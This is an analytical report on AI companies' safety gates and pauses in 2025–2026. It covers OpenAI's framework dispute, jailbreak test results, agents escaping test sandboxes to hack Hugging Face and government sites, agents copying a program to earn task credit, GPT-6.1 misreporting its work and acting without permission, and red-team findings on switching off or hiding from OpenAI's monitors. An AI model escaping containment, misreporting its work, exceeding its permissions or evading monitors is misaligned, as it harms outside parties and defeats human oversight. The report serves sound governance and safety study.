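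The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because by 2025 its staff could rerun tests they had written for earlier models, and a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. White found his by trying new combinations of tools, which takes an expert's time and cannot be scheduled to finish by a set date. Neither version of OpenAI's framework set a minimum testing time, so how much is enough is still a matter of judgement.

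Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published the second version of its framework, which it must have been preparing for some time. In it, OpenAI gives faster releases as a reason to rely on "scalable evaluations", meaning automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. OpenAI runs these tests on every covered model before deployment. If the Safety Advisory Group asks, it also does slower work, such as laboratory studies or long sessions with experts. It will use outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". Under this version, a quick review of the kind critics had called a lapse could comply with OpenAI's written rules.

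OpenAI also had to decide which releases needed a review. The framework covers a new or updated deployment only if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold that no existing safeguards report addresses. CyberScoop describes security researchers' concerns about GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that April without the usual safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model. That assessment may have been fair, but it also meant that OpenAI's own estimate of a model's abilities helped determine how closely anyone would examine them.

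### What the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. The accusation mattered legally because a California law that took effect in January requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reports the accusation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

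The disputed passage is in a table. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, one column requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". According to the column beside it, a model that could get around OpenAI's monitoring or break out of its isolated environment might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's control of every other danger. Long-range autonomy here means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

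The critics thought the High rating alone required the safeguards. OpenAI reads the two columns together, so that a model needs the safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, which the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

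The framework's text favours the critics. Its requirements column contains no condition about autonomy. Its separate proposal for a misalignment report already covers High models with long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity rule adds little. OpenAI could answer that the report is only a potential response, whereas the cybersecurity rule is a firm requirement. It could also argue that the framework tells staff to work out how a harm might happen and choose safeguards to match, so a model that isn't autonomous doesn't need a safeguard against a harm that requires autonomy.

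On either reading, OpenAI needed good evidence about autonomy. An appendix to the framework accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one way to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm, so even if the critics were right about the wording, OpenAI could have met the requirement by proving that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to do such harm.

OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy and had used substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, together with its experts' judgement. Some results in the system card suggest considerable autonomy. The model completed 80 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with about 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI took its performance as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new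 discoveries after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the problems in the security firm Irregular's harder test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. On autonomy, it reversed the burden of proof and used weak evidence to justify omitting a safeguard. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own interpretation.

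OpenAI was already monitoring how its staff used the model, and thought the results suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring worked only after the fact, and the company conceded that it could not prevent harm in the way that a full safeguards report on internal use would require. If the rule applied, OpenAI had therefore probably not met it. The missing protection concerned use by the company's own employees, although much of the public argument treated it as a condition for releasing the model to customers.

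A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the "full testing and governance process" and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI could have clarified the rule in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and said it expected models to reach the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It instead explained the rule on the day of the later launch, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was clarifying the rule or waiving it.

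OpenAI promised clearer wording in the next version of the Preparedness Framework. Since May, however, its Frontier Governance Framework has been the document that applies under California law. OpenAI calls that document's levels for loss of control "exploratory", except in the parts on self-improvement, so critics may find it harder to show that the company has broken them. In July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face seemed to have met the Critical standard while OpenAI was using it internally.

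### Safeguards that came before the release

Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and acted more cautiously. Its policy required the stronger ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but in one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic decided it could not rule out the danger and applied the protections provisionally when it released the model on 22 May.

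The measures included automated filters that check conversations in real time for dangerous biological content, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the model. Filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers, so the gate made Anthropic's commercial product more expensive to run and less useful to some customers.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. About a week before launching Opus 4, it amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand certain sophisticated insiders, including some employees with access to the systems that handle the model. Anthropic published the change, and few companies could stop such insiders. But outsiders cannot know whether Opus 4 would have met the old standard, or whether Anthropic would have held the model back if it had failed.

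OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex also belongs partly in this group. OpenAI says it spent months working on safeguards against misuse by hackers, building on the biology safeguards it introduced with ChatGPT agent in 2025. A two-stage monitor checked conversations about cybersecurity, and OpenAI sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Customers who often needed the most dangerous functions had to prove their identity.

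Tests found weaknesses in these safeguards. Hired testers submitted 21 candidates for universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that reliably get around the protections. Six worked completely and 14 in part. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that obtained forbidden answers to about 78 per cent of a set of test requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI judged the hired testers' jailbreaks "not blocking" because other layers of protection remained, and promised to fix the weaknesses. That decision is defensible only if the company had settled beforehand how many jailbreaks would be too many.

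Both companies had most of their protections ready when they needed them. Anthropic had been developing its filters for many months, and OpenAI had seen the High rating coming, so neither had to choose between its rule and its launch date. OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment were much less advanced in February 2026, and the company interpreted the requirement for them as not applying. Companies face a harder test when no adequate safeguard exists and following the rule means giving up a release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

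## AI training and evaluation runs in 2026: incidents, pauses and restarts

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it to the public. In most of the year's other cases, an AI company stopped a training or evaluation run only after its models had reached someone else's computers. Companies had also monitored some of this work less closely than they could have. Before July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal use and on RL training of its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), but the break-in at Hugging Face came from evaluations.

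### The evaluations that restarted in July

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of these runs, the company had not given the agents access to the internet or to one another, but some agents found ways to get both. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service.

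The security team opened an incident the next day. It closed a weakness it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that agents had been leaving messages for one another, although colleagues had noticed this more than a month earlier. On 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild, agents regained internet access and began exchanging messages again.

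Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to their test broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. AFP reported that nearly 700 agents were involved. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, following an alert about its own systems. By then, agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the alert to the Hugging Face attack a day later.

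In its account, OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment beforehand, but it names nobody who approved the evaluations or their restart. It also promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that staff could not be sure of this in July. The restart was a natural place for an approval gate, because work had stopped after something went wrong and somebody had to decide whether the repair was good enough.

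An approver could have asked whether anyone would monitor the evaluations, even though she could hardly have foreseen the software flaws the agents would find, some of which were previously unknown. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

She could also have looked at the test. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some may have had no known solution, and the agents rarely gave up. Before the restart, OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks and removed them, or given the models a way to stop.

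The evaluations ran without the public product's guardrails, which made isolating the test far more important. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew that the protections were clearly "insufficient for the model" and that such a test should run on machines with no internet connection.

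OpenAI's training records contained some of the evidence against running the test. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools did not work, and some earned rewards for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received credit for completing the task. OpenAI learned how common this behaviour had become only when it reviewed the run after the attack.

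The company also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is referring to its monitors as of August, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They focused on 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026), so the account of the warnings in May comes mainly from OpenAI.

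OpenAI had meanwhile paused staff access to the long-running model that published its results on GitHub. The model had followed a benchmark's public instructions instead of its users' instructions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model spent about an hour looking for a way around its restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access only after the model had posted the results, so this pause also came late, although the harm was slight.

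### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured tests. By mid-August, every major AI laboratory had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

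It is unclear who, if anyone, had checked the settings of these tests. A gate might have been more useful here than at OpenAI, whose agents got through a barrier that had passed its tests. Somebody can find a connection that a test should not have just by comparing the settings with the plan before the test starts, without judging the model's abilities. The delay in discovering the April break-in is also worrying, because Anthropic could have checked the settings of its later tests if it had known sooner.

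### What the August measures cost

In its first disclosure in July, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" and regularly briefing its board's Safety and Security Committee. These briefings kept the directors informed but did not require them to approve a restart.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The August announcements don't give a starting date for the hold, but it lasted 39 days if it began when OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to produce evidence that the large run would be safe.

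The two-week pause did not cover research models that OpenAI never meant to release, including the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had locked that model away, and a separate halt covered research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Even so, a trigger that depends on whether a model will be released is poorly suited to this danger, because release plans do not affect what the model can do during a test.

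Monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent extra computing power, which is the most precise figure for the overhead. A research team with a fixed amount of computing power for running models therefore loses about a sixth of its output, because it now needs 120 units to do what 100 did before. The overhead varies widely between jobs. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its research systems, but gave no figure.

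The 30-minute limit for resolving the most serious alerts starts when the system pages staff. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity, so a model could continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets, compared with the days the agents had in July.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced a halt to some of the work on Astra for a different reason: the model might be rated Critical in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may be the first time a frontier laboratory has committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI applied its written rule for Critical models on early evidence, before any known harm. But the delay was fairly short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra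 to selected customers on 3 September.

In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Then, on 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic could argue that pausing some environments is a smaller step than stopping RL training altogether, but it had still found enough risk in its own training to interrupt part of it.

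### The September escape and the second pause

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training, and it contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives 20 September, citing OpenAI's incident report. OpenAI's later statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, supports the later date. It says that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The 2 September date is probably a typo with the final zero missing.

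The public learned of the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developer keys for data at the Department of Education, and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. OpenAI said the agents had not disclosed any non-public information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's report links the pause to the escape on 20 September, although the order of the announcements made these incidents look like the cause.

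OpenAI may have stopped the affected run on 20 September and extended the halt to its other leading models over the following days. If so, the wider pause lasted less than 11 days. It eventually covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by the most capable models, so it was broader than the two-week pause in August.

If OpenAI assessed this research job individually, as it said in August it was doing, the assessment missed the error. But The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports OpenAI's claim that an AI monitor caught the incident. According to TechSpot's headline, the "kill switch failed". Both can be true, since detecting a problem and stopping the job are separate steps. The model reached the internet before anyone could stop it, but as far as is known, it did nothing worse there than talk to a chatbot.

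OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. It named no test that would show whether its confidence was justified. It then did much more testing than before the July restart. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their restrictions, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws, tightened its networks and improved its ability to shut down a job before it restarted training.

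The Straits Times reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, so the pause also protected people who have nothing to do with AI.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new arrangement, in which frontier models train and take tests offline. Pilling had recommended roughly this after the July attack. OpenAI may have hesitated because models learn useful skills by working with real websites and software, and building substitutes is expensive. But the August controls had left in place a connection that a configuration error could open.

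OpenAI said its testers had found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The statement came three weeks after training had restarted, too late for outsiders to question the decision to restart beforehand.

### The outside test of OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's confidence depends heavily on its monitors. The best outside evidence about them comes from a test that ran from 21 July to 11 August, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for ways to defeat the monitoring system. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published on 22 October, summarises the test.

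According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that between 75 and 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. The remaining 6 to 25 per cent had no monitor at all. The researchers also found two settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents, and a way for agents to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitors. Agents could in principle have exploited these flaws, but the summary does not claim that any did.

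OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received the full 61-page report and had the right to remove sensitive material from the public summary.

The results describe the system as it was on 21 July, so they cannot show how well OpenAI was monitoring its models in October. But they weaken its claim that monitors would have caught the July attack in time. That claim assumes the agents would have left the monitors alone, yet they spent days looking for weaknesses in whatever they could reach. An approver who accepts monitoring as a reason to let a run start should ask what share of the run's activity the monitors will cover and what happened when people tried to switch them off.

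### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. The decision was unrelated to an escape, and OpenAI said the model was not among those whose training it had just paused.

Mowshowitz quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

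This is the clearest case of the year in which a gate worked. The model was ready and its sponsors had a date in mind, but test results stopped the release. GPT-6 also gave OpenAI a natural pass mark, because it is hard to argue that a new version should be less honest than the one customers already have.

Sam Altman, however, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, GPT-6.1 was a poor product as well as an unsafe one, because a coding assistant that falsely reports having run tests will annoy paying customers. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted but its safety staff distrusted.

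OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 and tested it internally, so the gate did not stop the model from being built. The company hoped to use the same base model for further RL training. On 17 November, 50 days after the newspaper's report, it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI now describes the earlier decision as a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria. A seven-week delay is a real but bearable setback in a market where companies release new models almost every month.

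### A gate built into the software

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced the system behind its 35-second stop command. The system also makes approval harder to bypass. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the research jobs in which models produce output. Each job needs an identification number. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The software refuses if a researcher or a monitor has ended the job, and all requests are refused if Control Room itself breaks down.

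*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) also reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. This rule is much firmer than September's aspirational guidelines, and it covers evaluations as well as training. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, The Insider reports. Unlike the auditor in the invented laboratory, an auditor with these records could compare the runs executed with the runs approved.

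OpenAI has not explained who approves the safety cases for ordinary jobs, and whether the software refuses to number a job without a safety case or relies on the researcher to attach one. If hundreds of small jobs can share one general safety case, its approval may be little evidence that any one of them is safe. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or said how often it has ended a job. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone uses the power to stop a job.

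Later in November, Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen its security. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, when the model learns patterns from a vast amount of data. According to Exame, Anthropic also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. The pre-training delay is unusual because the company held back a run before it began, but Anthropic has said little about who made the decision or how long the delay lasted.

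Staff at both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. They were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic conceded that keeping a model inside would not remove the risk. Neither company had announced a general halt.

### Whether the pauses show that gates work

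OpenAI claims to have given up ground for safety, but critics can reply that most of the pauses followed an incident and that each company decided when to lift its own pauses.

| Date in 2026 | Work stopped or delayed | Known check beforehand | Reason | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations | Test of the isolated environment; no approver named | Security alert | After the break-in at Hugging Face |
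| By 20 July | Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model | Pre-deployment evaluations | Failures during staff use | After an unauthorised public post |
| Announced 18 August | RL training of OpenAI's deployment-bound models; its largest run | Not public | July attack and evidence about Astra | After the July attack |
| 7 August | Some work on Astra | Capability tests | Possible Critical rating | Before any known harm |
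| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some RL environments | Not public | Security and alignment concerns | After break-ins during tests |
| From 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Case-by-case assessment under the August controls | Escape during training | After limited internet access |
| Reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Poor results | Before release |
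| Reported 24 November | A stage of Anthropic's pre-training | Not public | Security work | Before the stage began |

Five of these eight stops came after something had gone wrong, so the critics are right about most of them. The other three deserve more credit, since in each a company held back work it wanted to do because of what it had measured or feared. The record probably leaves out some unpublicised refusals and certainly leaves out runs that went ahead without trouble, so three in eight is not a measure of how reliable the gates are.

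A stop after an incident can still lead to a proper gate if the restart requires evidence. OpenAI's restarts became more demanding between July and October. In July, it rebuilt one service and resumed its evaluations, and the agents escaped again almost immediately. In August, it assessed jobs one by one and expanded its monitoring. A model escaped in September, but a monitor detected it. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI attacked its own defences, found that they failed, and repaired them. This last restart meets the standard of a gate that changed the work, although it came only after two escapes.

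Who inside OpenAI could have refused to lift its pauses matters more than the fact that the company lifted them itself. OpenAI has not said whether the restart on 1 October needed the agreement of anyone who, like the Navy's submarine engineers, had no responsibility for the schedule, or whether anyone argued for waiting longer. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping". By then, both companies had adopted the milder word "pacing".

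Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a more basic objection. He thinks OpenAI starts from the position that RL training must go on and that it will try to minimise incidents. In his view, before a company trains at all, it should have to guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not if a run could do unlimited harm.

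A literal guarantee would probably end this kind of training, since no engineer can prove that complicated software has no unknown flaws. Heelan is still right that the burden of proof should fall on the lab. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation and gained nothing from it. In July, OpenAI's staff resumed the tests because they knew of no remaining problem, the same reasoning NASA used to launch Challenger in the cold. Offline training is a better answer to Heelan than more monitoring, because an offline agent has to break out of its isolation before it can harm anyone outside.

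## Why a lab would skip its own gate: competition and the clauses that allow it

When a laboratory trains a model offline or holds a run until somebody approves it, outsiders such as Hugging Face get much of the protection, but the laboratory bears the burden, and its rivals may use the time to overtake it. Researchers have modelled this problem as a race in which each team can go faster by taking less care. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited their rivals' behaviour as a reason to leave themselves some freedom in their safety policies.

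### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

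A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while one with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra ε risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that value is 1 or more. With more teams, each has less to lose from causing a disaster, because it would probably not have won anyway.

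The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2. A µ of 2 means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting safety would benefit them. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. A leader who is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving e reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

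There are exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both µ and e are low.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to their model's ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's laboratories publish test scores with their AI models and can see roughly where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores could make the race more dangerous. In *People must remain in control of the future*, however, OpenAI says it is publishing them because it wants to help establish a shared measure of progress.

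A newer model is closer to OpenAI's view. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. This result and the 2013 one can both be right. In the 2013 model, each team sets its safety level only once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to win. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use that knowledge to check whether a rival is holding back. But OpenAI's scores are of limited use for this check because they come from its own internal code and, as InfoCom reports, outsiders can't verify them.

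The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption may fit a superintelligence, but it doesn't fit the accidents of 2026, in which models broke into other people's computers during tests. Some of those models were never meant for release.

### Five numbers and a decision

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows the choice facing one laboratory. Suppose its gate would delay a training run but make an accident less likely. If the lab considers only its own interests, it keeps the gate when

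b × Δp × H > q × V

Here, Δp is the reduction in the probability of an accident, H is the harm an accident would do, and b is the share of that harm the lab would bear. The term q is the chance that the delay makes the lab lose first place, and V is the value of first place to the lab.

Suppose Δp is 0.04, H is 1,000, b is 0.5, q is 0.4 and V is 100. The gate reduces the lab's expected harm by 0.5 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 20, but the lab loses an expected 0.4 × 100 = 40 because it may miss first place, so it skips the gate. For society as a whole, the gate prevents an expected harm of 40, and little is lost if the lab misses first place because a rival gets the prize instead.

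If every rival, including foreign ones, accepts the same delay, q falls to zero. The gate is still worth 20 and no longer makes the lab fall behind, so the lab keeps it without having to become more altruistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). An American delay of a few weeks would therefore leave q close to zero. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

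Liability raises b. If courts made the lab pay for all the harm, b would be 1 and the gate would be worth 40, exactly what it costs, so even full liability would leave this lab undecided. In practice, b is also capped because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the lab's total wealth were 300, it could bear at most 0.3 of the harm, and the gate would be worth at most 12 to it. Both Amodei and his frequent critic Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, want to preserve companies' liability but doubt that it is enough without regulation.

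A recent accident raises the lab's estimate of Δp. Its engineers might believe in June that a gate would prevent an accident in one run out of 25. If a break-in in July raises that estimate to one in 10, the gate becomes worth 50 and they keep it. This explanation fits the timing of OpenAI's August controls. It suggests that the effect will fade if a year passes without an accident, and that it will be weaker at companies that only read about the break-in.

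A large lead lowers q. When q is 0.1, the lab loses only 10 by using the gate. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A company level with its rivals would have fallen behind in those four months.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that position in the race may matter even more than the formula implies. Players repeatedly chose between safe moves and unsafe ones, which sped up their progress but increased the risk to themselves. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Players' unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition rather than on the level of risk or their own attitude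 to risk. If managers behave like these players, a lab that is behind may skip its gate even when an accident would harm it more than the delay. The game is only weak evidence about a real company, though, where lawyers and a board are also involved.

### Reputation, staff and lost time

A lab that skips its gate also risks being found out even if nothing goes wrong, which the formula leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this risk in a race model, where teams that ignore safety may be exposed and customers then refuse their products. In the example above, a one-in-four chance of exposure that wiped out the whole prize would reduce the lab's expected gain by 25. Added to the 20 for accidents, this would exceed the 40 lost to delay, and the lab would keep its gate. The effect depends on customers caring about safety and being able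 to see a violation. Few customers can see how a company approved a training run, though they can see when a product behaves badly.

A company's staff can see much more, and many of them could work for a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they had turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits had done this, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that other companies had followed within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy.

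OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides some independent evidence that companies copy one another's safety procedures. It acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. However, copying another company's reports is much easier than copying its delays. Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise a safety practice to seem like a good fit for the company, and that a firm racing to be first so that it can set a good example still speeds up everyone else.

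Accidents also use up the time a lab hoped to save. OpenAI's quick restart in July led to a much longer interruption, so a few days' check beforehand would have saved time overall. A manager who wants only to win should therefore keep a gate that prevents frequent, long interruptions. The formula's bleak result applies better to rare disasters, which most labs that skip a precaution will never experience.

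Delay can reduce the revenue a developer earns from a model, which gives it a reason to skip the gate. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's huge training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period if rivals keep going. If everyone delays, the period starts later but stays the same length, although the company still has to pay for its computers in the meantime.

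### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safety requirement because a rival does not meet it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has one under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

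OpenAI argues that its safeguards can do less good once a careless competitor has raised the danger for everyone. This is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, another model's refusal to explain it protects few people, while its filters still block harmless questions and annoy customers.

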